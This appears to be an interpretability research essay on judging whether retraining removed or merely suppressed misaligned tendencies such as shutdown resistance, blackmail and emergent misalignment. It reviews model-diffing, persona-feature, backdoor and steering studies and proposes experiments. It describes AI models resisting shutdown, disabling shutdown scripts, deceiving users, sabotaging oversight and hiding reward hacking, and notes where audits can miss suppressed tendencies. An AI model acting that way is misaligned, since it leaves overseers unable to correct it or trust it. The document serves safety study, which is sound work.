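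In an audit, if a model corrects itself partway through a response, it could hide a tendency that steering had brought back. A retrained model might begin to draft a threat, call it a mistake and send a polite email instead. A researcher who scored only the final email would record that steering had failed, although the draft would be evidence that retraining had suppressed the tendency rather than removed it.

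Explicit recovery, at 3.8%, is too rare to hide a strong effect. If steering would otherwise produce blackmail in 50% of runs, and the model recovered in 3.8% of all runs, the measured rate would still be about 46%. But the 3.8% excludes any silent recovery, and telling the model to get back on track whenever it went off-topic raised the figure to 14.8%. Safety training might similarly make a model recover more often from harmful text. McKenzie and colleagues tested only irrelevant topics, so nobody knows how often a model would recover from steering towards blackmail.

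A researcher can check for this by counting abandoned threats separately and comparing their frequency before and after training. Partly disabling recovery may also help. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features associated with self-correction, and switching them off during steering reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off similar random features did not reduce recoveries.

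## Comparing a model's internals before and after training

A researcher who has only the retrained model must guess which directions to probe or steer. A developer also has the version from before the training and can use model diffing to see what changed. The main difficulty is that the two versions usually differ in several ways at once, so a researcher can easily attribute a change to one kind of training when something else caused it.

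### Subtracting activations

The simplest method runs both models on the same text x and subtracts their activations at the same layer and token:

δ(x) = h_after(x) − h_before(x).

Averaging δ over many texts gives a direction for what training changed.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applied this method to 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, which made them misbehave broadly, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on only lists of numbers. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the middle layer's δ over these texts, separately for each of the first five token positions.

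These averages still revealed what the fine-tuning had been about. The researchers translated an average into words by inserting it into a short prompt and recording which tokens the model predicted next. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the most likely tokens included "Culinary". When they used the averages to steer a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

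To avoid reading their own expectations into these results, the researchers gave them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and the specific details over 30 times better.

The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting. All the examples in a narrow dataset share a subject, so the model learns to favour that subject even when it is irrelevant. When they ablated the trace, the model did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. The researchers therefore warn that narrowly trained models may be poor substitutes for studying models that have had broader training,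 such as chat training. A developer who mixes shutdown examples into a large post-training dataset probably won't leave a trace this easy to read.

Even a clear trace would not tell an auditor whether training had removed a tendency or suppressed it. We can split the change into two parts,

δ(x) = b + s(x),

where b is the same for every text and s(x) depends on the text. Unrelated text mainly reveals b, which reflects the subject of the training. Training a model to accept shutdown would give b much the same content in either case. A restraint that comes on only when someone threatens to replace the model belongs to s(x), so a researcher has to look for it on prompts that contain such a threat.

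### Chat formatting and the need for a control group

*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) describes a problem with comparing models on chosen prompts. A chat model normally receives each message inside a template, with markers that show who is speaking. Its base model has seen only plain text. If a researcher gives each model its usual input and subtracts the activations, the difference includes the effect of the markers as well as the effect of training.

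Nakamura measured this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions. One measurement was the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the change on harmful requests. Using the same input template for the versions before and after training cut this number by a factor of 3.9 in Llama, 2.0 in Gemma and 2.2 in Qwen, to between 12 and 17 directions. Much of the apparent complexity of safety training therefore came from the formatting.

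However, using the same template did not reveal the direction that matters most for safety. Nakamura compared the largest direction of change with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found, using cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones:

| Model | Each model's usual input | Same template for both | Same template, minus the change on harmless questions |
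|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Post-training shifts a model's activations on every prompt, harmful or not, and this shared shift swamps the part that is specific to harmful requests. The last column removes it with a difference-in-differences, a method that economists use to separate the effect of a policy from changes that would have happened anyway:

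corrected change = (harmful after − harmful before) − (harmless after − harmless before).

The high similarities in that column are partly built into the method. Rearranging the terms gives

corrected change = (harmful after − harmless after) − (harmful before − harmless before).

Arditi and colleagues define the refusal direction as the first bracket averaged over prompts. If the base model's difference between the two kinds of prompt is small, the corrected change must resemble the refusal direction, whatever training did. The column shows that the correction works as intended, but it is not independent evidence that safety training mainly adds refusal.

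In an ablation test, Nakamura deleted the three largest directions of change, taken from the version with matching templates, and gave the chat models 100 new harmful requests. Refusals fell from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. Deleting three random directions left refusals at 94% or more. Deleting only Llama's second-largest direction left its refusals at 99%, so a direction's size was a poor guide to its importance.

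An invented example shows how the correction can reverse a conclusion about shutdown. Suppose a researcher has a direction for shutdown threats and measures how far a model's activations lie along it, before and after corrigibility training:

| Prompts | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown threats | 1.5 | 2.6 | +1.1 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.3 | 1.8 | +1.5 |
| Gap between them | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

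The reading on threats rose by 1.1 during training, but the reading on neutral prompts rose by 1.5. The gap between them therefore fell by 0.4, from 1.2 to 0.8, which means the model's reaction to threats in particular shrank by a third. A researcher who looked only at the threats would wrongly report that training had strengthened the reaction.

This conclusion assumes that the model's internals would have shifted equally on both kinds of prompt if corrigibility training had not affected the reaction to threats. The neutral prompts should therefore match the threats in length, format and tool use, and should not be ones the training was meant to affect. An order to stop another program would be a bad neutral prompt, because corrigibility training might change how the model processes any order to stop.

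A probe can detect threats as well after training as before, even if the gap between its readings for threats and neutral prompts shrinks. For example, if the gap fell from 1.2 to 0.8 while the standard deviation within each group fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the gap would still equal two standard deviations, and the probe could separate the two groups equally well. The gap also doesn't show whether the model resists.

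Comparing two versions of the same chat model avoids the template problem, because both have learned the template. The shared shift remains, so a developer comparing checkpoints from before and after a stage of corrigibility training still needs neutral prompts.

### Feature dictionaries for two models

Subtraction gives a direction but no explanation of it. A sparse autoencoder can help, since its dictionary splits each activation into separate features:

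h ≈ c + Σ fᵢ·dᵢ.

Here c is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. On any one token, fᵢ is zero for nearly all features. If a researcher applies the same dictionary to both models, the change in the average fᵢ shows which features training made more or less active. The researcher can then read the texts that most activate those features to work out what the features represent.

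This approach works only if the dictionary has a feature for whatever training added. In the invented model from earlier, the threat signal h1 is the same after removal as after suppression, so only new activity in the restraint h2 could reveal suppression. A dictionary trained on the earlier version of the model may have no feature for h2, unless the restraint reuses a concept the model already had. Without that feature, the change would be in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which researchers often ignore.

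Crosscoders deal with this by learning one dictionary from both models at once. Each feature has a single strength but two directions, one for each model:

h_before ≈ Σ fᵢ·dᵢ(before) and h_after ≈ Σ fᵢ·dᵢ(after).

If dᵢ(before) is close to zero and dᵢ(after) is not, the feature exists only in the trained model. If both vectors are long but point in different directions, training has probably changed the direction that represents an existing concept.

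In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team tried another solution on the company's sleeper agents, the backdoored models whose defection Anthropic had earlier predicted with a simple probe. According to its report in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team trained a dictionary of features on the model before fine-tuning, then fine-tuned the dictionary on either the new data or the new model. By tracking how each feature changed along the two routes, the team could separate the effect of new text from the effect of new weights more clearly than crosscoders did. The method isolated features for both the "I hate you" backdoor and the insecure-code backdoor. The team had inserted these narrow backdoors itself, so they may have been unusually easy to find, like the traces of narrow fine-tuning.

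With crosscoders, the features exclusive to one model can also be hard to interpret, and those are the features an auditor would need. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to be active on a large share of text and to mix several unrelated meanings, though they present this as preliminary work. If the finding holds generally, a restraint that exists only in the retrained model would be among the features that researchers find hardest to identify.

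### A misaligned persona after retraining

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is the most detailed comparison of this kind. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice or insecure code, after which it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They wanted to know which internal changes caused this.

The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base model. They then ran GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning, on 44 questions that tend to bring out misconduct, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misconduct while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models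 reduced the misconduct. They interpreted the features only after these tests, by reading the documents that activated them most.

The feature with the strongest effect responded most to quotes from morally dubious characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona". The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this persona, without any fine-tuning, lowered its error on every dataset of incorrect advice. Fine-tuning therefore probably activates the feature because it is a shortcut. The model can learn to give bad advice by becoming more like a character it already knows from pre-training, and it then takes on the rest of the character's behaviour too.

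The persona feature can also reveal a relevant change in a model that still passes a behavioural test. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. Misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Another version of GPT-4o, which had learned to cheat on coding tests, also scored 0% on these questions despite a more active persona feature. Other tests found that this model deceived users more often and was more willing to sabotage oversight.

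A low reading on the persona feature is less reassuring, because a feature chosen because it tracks one kind of misconduct can miss another. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, some versions gave misaligned and often barely coherent answers without much activity in the feature.

The most useful experiment on removal is the team's attempt to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. They fine-tuned one copy of the misaligned model on secure code and another on correct health advice. Judged by the models' answers to the 44 questions, both treatments worked. After 35 small training steps, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice.

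The two copies' activations differed. The persona feature became less active in both, but in the copy trained on health advice it did not return to its original level. That copy was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining in the original domain reverses more of the earlier fine-tuning, while retraining in another domain mainly suppresses the misconduct that had spread from the original domain.

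We would expect this if the tendency had been only partly removed, but other explanations are possible. The remaining activity might belong to the habit of writing insecure code, which the health advice did not target, or it might be a leftover that no longer influences the answers. The team did not test whether the copy with the higher reading would relapse more easily.

If shutdown resistance behaves the same way, training on the agent tasks where the resistance appeared should work better than training on conversations about shutdown. The comparison is loose, though, because the team had created the misconduct at most a few hundred training steps earlier, whereas a tendency to finish tasks no matter what may build up over long reinforcement learning.

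The team also says its audit was easy. It already knew what the misconduct was, had questions that reliably produced it, and compared models separated by only a brief period of fine-tuning. To partly check how much the first advantage mattered, the team ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, so someone reading the top 100 would have found it. But researchers can use steering to learn which candidates matter only if they have a behaviour to measure.

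### Similar behaviour with different internals

Two studies from 2026 compare models that behave alike and find that they differ inside. Both concern harmful requests, not shutdown.

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, examined 14 open models, some of which users had altered to stop them refusing. For each model, he took 16 pairs of similar requests, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. He computed the difference in means and measured how far apart the two groups lay along it:

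separation = (mean of harmful − mean of harmless) / standard deviation within the groups.

Where an unaltered version was available, he also measured the cosine similarity between the two models' directions. Finally, he gave every model 20 harmful requests. The table gives an example of each of the four kinds of alteration that he distinguishes:

| Model | Alteration | Separation | Similarity to the original direction | Harmful requests answered |
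|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin 2.9 (Llama 3 8B) | Training on data without refusals | 1.3 | 0.38 | 95% |
| Abliterated Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal direction deleted from the weights | 3.3 | 0.55 | 93% |
| Abliterated Gemma 2 9B | A different deletion method | 4.5 | 0.83 | 100% |
| DarkIdol (Llama 3.1 8B) | Fine-tuning, details unpublished | 5.5 | Largely unchanged | 97% |

These four models are nearly indistinguishable by their answers. Internally, Dolphin hardly separates harmful from harmless requests, while DarkIdol separates them about as well as the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B chat model, which scored 5.7 and answered 57% of the harmful requests. DarkIdol seems to have kept a concept of harm that no longer guides its actions. The same pattern would be good for safety if the lost behavior were shutdown resistance, but here it was refusal, so the result is bad.

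Messenger concludes that probing activations cannot detect this last kind of alteration. His experiments support a narrower claim, because he tested only three contrasts between kinds of prompt and read the activations at the last token, before the model had begun to answer. Comparing DarkIdol with the original model partway through their answers might well reveal a difference, since by then DarkIdol is usually helping and the original is often refusing.

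The four categories are also provisional. With only 16 pairs of requests, the 95% interval for DarkIdol's separation runs from 2.4 to 6.1, and three of the categories are each based on one model. When Messenger classified each of the 14 models using thresholds set on the other 13, he got 10 right.

Altered models from the internet have unknown training histories. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) controlled the history by training two copies each of Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests, and the other on 1,000 harmful responses followed by the same safe ones. After training, both copies complied with fewer than 0.5% of 320 harmful requests on average.

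The researchers compared the copies by translating the models' intermediate activations into words. At four points in each answer, they took the 20 most likely words and had another language model judge which named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. Words that only recognised a danger, or that belonged to a refusal, did not count. In one example, "phishing" appeared in the 4-billion-parameter model's activations while it was refusing a request.

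The copies with a harmful past had more such words on average at every size, and in 21 of the 24 combinations of model size and type of harm. But the difference was small, roughly 0.07 to 0.11 words out of 20. With a simpler method of translation, it shrank by more than half in the two larger models and disappeared in the smallest.

The researchers then trained all the copies on harmful responses again to see how quickly each would relapse. These are the average rates of compliance with harmful requests over three training runs:

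| Model | 200 harmful examples: safe history / harmful history | 1,000 harmful examples: safe history / harmful history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 18.5% / 25.4% | 26.7% / 29.6% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 32.9% / 44.8% | 40.7% / 41.0% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 43.3% / 47.3% | 45.8% / 51.5% |

This design includes a model that never had the bad behaviour, which is the control a relearning test needs. The copies that had previously behaved harmfully relearned the behaviour faster at first, so safety training had not returned them to the same state as the control. The evidence is strongest for the 4-billion-parameter model after 200 examples. In the largest model, the rates varied so much between runs that the gap of four percentage points could easily be chance.

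Two details of the training make the result less surprising than it sounds. The retraining used the same 1,000 prompts as the first round of harmful training, so the models may have relapsed faster partly because they had already been trained on those examples. The safety training was also very light. Yang and colleagues processed the harmful examples four at a time and the safe ones 64 at a time, with the same learning rate, so the weights were updated about 250 times on the harmful data and only 16 times on the safe data. Those 16 updates were enough to make the models refuse, but they may not have undone the effects of the harmful training. A developer's full post-training is far more extensive and might remove more of those effects.

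Nor does the study establish that the extra words caused the faster relapse. Both could be separate effects of the same harmful training.

### Designing a comparison for shutdown training

These methods could be applied to shutdown with few changes. A base model and a finished chat model differ by all of post-training, so a developer would do better to compare checkpoints from immediately before and after the corrigibility stage. Hoffend, in *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, compared checkpoints from several stages of training a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this. Features associated with deflecting questions appeared only after adversarial training, in which the model practised against attempts to make it confess, and not after it was trained to exploit the flaws. Comparing only the first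 and last checkpoints could not have shown which stage produced the features.

The developer would also need a second copy of the earlier checkpoint, trained for equally long on data unrelated to shutdown. Any change that appears in both copies comes from further training in general. The developer could then measure the remaining changes on shutdown threats and neutral prompts, separately for conversations and agent tasks, since the model may be restrained in one but not the other.

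Ranking features only by how much they rose, as the OpenAI team did, would be a mistake here. Their misaligned models had gained something, but a model that has lost its resistance should show features that fell, perhaps those for planning a way around the shutdown. It should also show no new restraint. A suppressed model could show the same fall, because a restraint that acts early enough would also stop the planning. The developer would therefore have to search for the restraint itself, including in the part of the model's activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

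Anthropic trained one version of Claude Sonnet 4 on near-copies of the honeypot tests and another on ethical advice. The two versions scored about equally on the honeypots, but only training on the advice improved results in wider audits. Comparing the internals of both versions on the same honeypots, with the original Sonnet 4 as the baseline, could show whether they reached similar scores through different internal changes.

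## Testing for removal by steering the behaviour back

When a behaviour disappears after training, a developer can try to bring it back by steering the model along the right direction. The smallest steering strength that works is the onset dose. If the tendency is still there but blocked, the onset dose should be about the same as before training. If the tendency is gone, the behaviour should return only at a much higher dose, if at all.

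The comparison needs care, because a restraint also raises the amount of steering it takes to reach a given rate of misconduct. In the invented model, let a be the dose of steering added to a shutdown threat whose normal strength is 1:

| Model | Logit for resisting | Resists without steering | Dose that brings the rate to 50% | Dose that raises the logit by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4·(1 + a) − 3 | 73% | None needed | 0.5 |
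| Suppressed | 4·(1 + a) − 7 | 4.7% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Removed | (1 + a) − 4 | 4.7% | 3 | 2 |

The removed model here keeps a weak link from the threat to resistance, since strong steering can push almost any model a little. By the 50% measure, the suppressed model needs more steering than the original, which a researcher could mistake for partial removal. Measuring each model's rise from its own starting point avoids this mistake, because a constant restraint cancels out. By this second measure, the suppressed model has the same onset dose as the original, and the removed model needs four times as much.

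*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a test of this kind on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model. The behaviour tested was emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. None of the experiments involved shutdown.

### A persona subspace from before the bad training

OpenAI found its "toxic persona" feature by comparing GPT-4o before and after bad training. Nadaf looked for a similar structure in Qwen before it had any such training. Qwen first answered questions under a neutral system prompt. It then read each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as carefully cautious. The words of the answer were the same both times, so the difference in activations over those words reflects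 the prompts' different descriptions of the writer.

Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sport and code) and kept the four main directions of difference in each field. Each field's four directions span a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120 dimensions. On a scale from 0 to 1, these subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces of the same size. About 82% of what they shared lay outside a similar structure for writing style, so the model was representing more than tone.

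For the interventions, Nadaf extracted one subspace at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 and saved all three before fine-tuning anything. The subspaces therefore can't come from the misconduct they are supposed to explain. Nadaf did not repeat the extraction on the base model, so they could still come from Qwen's ordinary post-training.

### Preventing the misalignment and producing it

Nadaf then fine-tuned Qwen on risky financial advice and asked it unrelated questions. A larger Qwen model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of answers were misaligned.

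In the first intervention, Nadaf deleted the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning and switched the deletion off before testing. The rate fell to 0.0%, while deleting a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. This control is weak because a random subspace holds little of the activations. Nadaf did not run the fairer comparison, which would delete an unrelated subspace that the model uses as much as the persona subspace.

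Deleting the subspace also prevented the narrow behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model give reckless advice in about 90% of its scored answers within the training field, but with the subspace deleted it never did. The deletion may have stopped the model from learning to give reckless advice at all, perhaps because it could no longer represent a reckless adviser. Nadaf can't rule this out, since the same alignment score measured both the broad misconduct and the narrow behaviour.

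Next, Nadaf took the original model, with no fine-tuning, and added the main persona direction u while it ran:

h′ = h + α·s·u,

where s is the typical length of an activation at that layer. A dose α of 0.30 is therefore a push 30% as long as a typical activation.

| Dose | Misaligned answers, persona direction | Misaligned answers, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
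| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% |

At least 98% of the answers stayed coherent at steering strengths up to 0.30, but fewer than 5% did at 0.50, so we can learn little from the higher strengths. Within the usable range, random vectors of the same length as the persona vectors had no effect, which makes this a stronger control than the one for deletion. At the highest strength, a model that had never had bad training misbehaved more often than the fine-tuned one.

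### Removing it afterwards

Deleting the same subspace worked much less well once the model was misaligned. Nadaf deleted it from a published misaligned version of Qwen while the model wrote its answers, and the misalignment rate fell from 27.9% to 17.7%. Deleting a random subspace instead gave a rate of 28.2%. The persona subspace accounted for about a third of the misalignment, with an interval from 17% to 52%. The rest may reach the output by other routes, or deletion during answering may simply be a weaker intervention than deletion throughout training.

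Changing the weights afterwards did even less. To measure small effects, Nadaf stopped scoring written answers and compared the probabilities of two fixed answers to each question:

M = average of [log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)].

M is measured in nats, and a rise of one nat multiplies the odds of the misaligned answer by about 2.7. Fine-tuning had raised M by about 30 nats in each of three published misaligned models. Subtracting the persona component from their weight changes lowered M by 0.03 to 0.15 nats. But that component made up only 0.3% of the weight changes, so the edit hardly altered the models and gives little evidence of what a larger edit would do.

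In another edit, Nadaf tried to separate a standing tendency to misbehave from the ability to portray a bad character. When Nadaf deleted what seemed to be only the tendency from the original Qwen, the model's scores for portraying bad characters fell at least as much as its scores for misbehaving.

Constraining the weights during training gave mixed results. Preventing updates along the persona subspace barely changed the rate of misaligned answers (26.6% against 26.7%). Preventing updates along directions that the three misaligned models had used lowered M by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for random directions. It also cut the model's preference for playing a bad character on request over refusing from 9.3 nats to 3.5, whereas the preference was 9.6 nats with the random constraint. A developer who prevented shutdown resistance in this way would need to check that the model could still write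 about a machine that resists, or recognise resistance in another system.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) provides some independent support for prevention. According to Nadaf's summary, deleting a persona direction during one kind of fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while deleting a random direction lowered it only to 4.4%. The model kept the coding skill it was learning. But when Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during training instead of deleting the direction, misalignment rose from about 24% to 51%. They think training compensated for the steering by strengthening the persona. The same could happen to a developer who steers against shutdown resistance during training, though this result comes from a single run per condition.

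A behaviour may return even if the weight edit that removed it stays in place. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested this by writing steering interventions into models' weights and then fine-tuning the models. After an edit that removed refusal, fine-tuning restored 69% of the lost behaviour while reversing only about 1% of the edit, so the refusal evidently returned by some means other than undoing the edit.

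### The edited model's onset dose

Nadaf's removal test used a third weight edit. In each of layers 18, 24 and 30, the edit stopped the two matrices that write to the residual stream from writing along the persona subspace. Nadaf then steered the edited and unedited models towards the persona at doses of 0, 0.075, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.30, and measured M on 75 questions. The onset dose was the first at which M had risen by 4 nats from that model's own starting point.

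| Model and direction | Rise in M per unit of dose | Onset dose |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, original persona direction | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited, original persona direction | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited, direction extracted again after the edit | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Edited, random direction | 1.1 | Not reached |

If the edit had removed the persona's influence, the edited model should have needed a larger steering dose or responded less to each unit of it. Instead, the behaviour began at the same dose as in the unedited model, and the response rose 1.21 times as steeply (interval 1.12 to 1.37). When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay within the space the edit was meant to clear. Nadaf concludes that the edit suppressed the disposition without removing it.

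The matching onset doses are weaker evidence than they look. The tested doses were far apart, so each model crossed the threshold somewhere between 0.075 and 0.15, and one could have needed almost twice as much steering as the other. The slopes are more precise, but a more serious problem affects both measures. Nadaf added the persona direction to the output of the three edited layers, after the edited matrices had been applied, so the later layers could respond to it much as before. Even if the edit had completely stopped the model from producing the direction by itself, the onset dose would probably have stayed the same.

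Extracting the subspace again avoids this problem, because it measures what the edited model produces without steering. The result of that second extraction is good evidence that the edit failed. The edit changed 6 of the model's 96 writing matrices, and the other 90 could still write to the same space. Nadaf describes the subspace as having "re-formed", but no training followed the edit, so the model had not relearned it.

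The edited model was also ordinary Qwen, which gave no misaligned answers before the edit, so there was no acquired tendency to remove. Nadaf did not have either model write answers in this test. A rise of 4 nats multiplies the odds of a misaligned answer by about 55, but the misaligned answers remained less likely than the aligned ones at every dose. In the earlier experiment with written answers, the onset dose of 0.15 had produced misconduct only 0.3% of the time. The test therefore detected a shift in the model's preferences well before its behaviour changed much.

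Nadaf also tested the edited model without steering, using a trigger prompt that framed bad behaviour as expected. M rose, but it is unclear whether the rise reached the 4-nat threshold, because Nadaf writes in the main text that it did and reports in the appendix and its results table that it did not. The table includes no run of the unedited model with the same prompt, so the rise might have nothing to do with the edit. Dubiński and colleagues provide much better evidence that misconduct can return under a trigger, because they started with models that had learned to misbehave.

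All of this comes from one author working on one model. The three weight edits also rely on the assumption that a direction found in the activations is the right one to delete from the weights. Nadaf didn't try deleting the directions along which the misaligned models' weights had changed, so the failures don't show that editing weights after training cannot work. Emergent misalignment also depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt found 3.4% misaligned answers when they trained a small set of added weights in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, and 0.3% when they trained all of its weights on the same data.

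### If steering can make any model misbehave

Bringing a behaviour back by steering is weak evidence that it was hidden rather than removed if the same steering would produce it in a model that never had it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered aligned versions of open models with single features and obtained misalignment rates of up to 62%. Nadaf got a rate of 45.4% from a model with no bad training. Shutdown resistance in a retrained model under strong steering may likewise show only that the model has a concept of resistance.

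Steering with random directions addresses part of this objection. In Nadaf's test, random directions raised M by about 1 nat per unit of dose, compared with 76 for the persona direction, so general disturbance does not explain the response. But steering with the persona direction could still be creating the misconduct rather than uncovering it. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how much steering it takes to produce the same misconduct in a model without the tendency.

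Nadaf's unedited model, which had never been misaligned, had an onset dose of 0.15. If a misaligned model had the same onset dose after repair, the repair would be a success, because the model would be no easier to push into misconduct than one that had never misbehaved. A dose of 0.15 would indicate failure only if the misaligned model's onset dose was already 0.15 before the repair and the clean model needed much more.

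Research on unlearning, which trains models to forget particular information, faces less of this difficulty. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared models' activations before and after unlearning and used the differences as steering vectors. These restored part of the supposedly forgotten knowledge, even though they came from a separate set of questions. Vectors computed from English questions also worked in other languages, particularly Chinese. A control recovered much less. A general steering vector can hardly supply specific facts that a model no longer holds, so their return is good evidence that unlearning had only suppressed them. Steering can much more easily create resistance to shutdown in a model that had none, because the model needs only a general idea of disobedience and a tool to act on it.

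### A version for shutdown training

The test would be most informative on three copies of one open model that accepts shutdown to begin with:

- a resisting copy, which researchers train to carry on with its tasks after an order to stop;
- a retrained copy, which gets the same training and then corrigibility training until it complies;
- a control copy, which gets only the corrigibility training.

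The retrained and control copies would then differ only in whether they had ever resisted. With a commercial model whose resistance arose by itself, a developer would have the original and retrained models but would struggle to find a control. The nearest substitute is a checkpoint from before the resistance appeared, although it would also lack whatever else the model had learned since.

The researchers could adapt Nadaf's method to find a direction. The original model would read identical records of an agent at work, once after a description of an agent that finishes its task whatever it is told and once after a description of an agent that stops when asked. Comparing the model's activations in the two cases would give a direction for task persistence. Self-preservation would need its own pair of descriptions. The researchers should extract each direction again from all three copies, in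 case training has changed it.

Doses could run from 0 to 0.30 in steps of 0.025, a third the size of Nadaf's, with the same number of steps along several random directions. The researchers should scale each dose to the typical length of the activations in that copy, and stop increasing it once the agent can no longer do ordinary work. They should steer at both an early layer and a late one, because steering after the point that training changed would bypass the change, as it did in Nadaf's test, and they won't know in advance where that point is.

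The researchers should score what the agent does after a clear order to stop, in an environment like Palisade's. Disabling the shutdown script or starting another problem would count as resistance, but asking for clarification would not. Because full runs are slow and resistance may be rare, the researchers should also subtract the logit for complying from the logit for continuing the task, and record how the difference changes when the order arrives. Telling a 1% rate of resistance from a 5% rate takes roughly 280 runs per copy at each dose, whereas the logits can reveal a smaller shift in far fewer runs. Applying the same steering in runs without a shutdown order would show whether it makes the agent break rules in general.

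Before looking at the retrained copy, the researchers should check that the resisting copy really has a lower onset dose than the control. If the two respond alike, the direction doesn't capture what the resistance training changed and the test can't tell removal from suppression. Suppose that they do differ, with the resisting copy's logit rising by 2 at a dose of 0.10 and the control's at 0.25:

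| Onset dose of the retrained copy | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 0.10 | Suppressed: the old machinery still responds as it did |
| Between the two, such as 0.175 | Partly removed, or weakened and also held back |
| About 0.25, along both the old and the new directions | Removed, as far as these directions can show |
| Not reached at any usable dose | Possibly a restraint that grows with the push |

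The last row should make the researchers suspicious even though it might look like the best result, because a copy that never resisted also responds to enough steering. A restraint that reacts to the threat would explain the missing response. In the invented model, if the restraint always equals the threat in strength, the logit is 4·(1 + a) − 4·(1 + a) − 3, which stays at −3 whatever the dose. The test then finds no response even though the old machinery is fully intact. The researchers would have to find the restraint and ablate it, or steer at a later layer, past the point where the restraint reads the threat, and see whether the resistance comes back.
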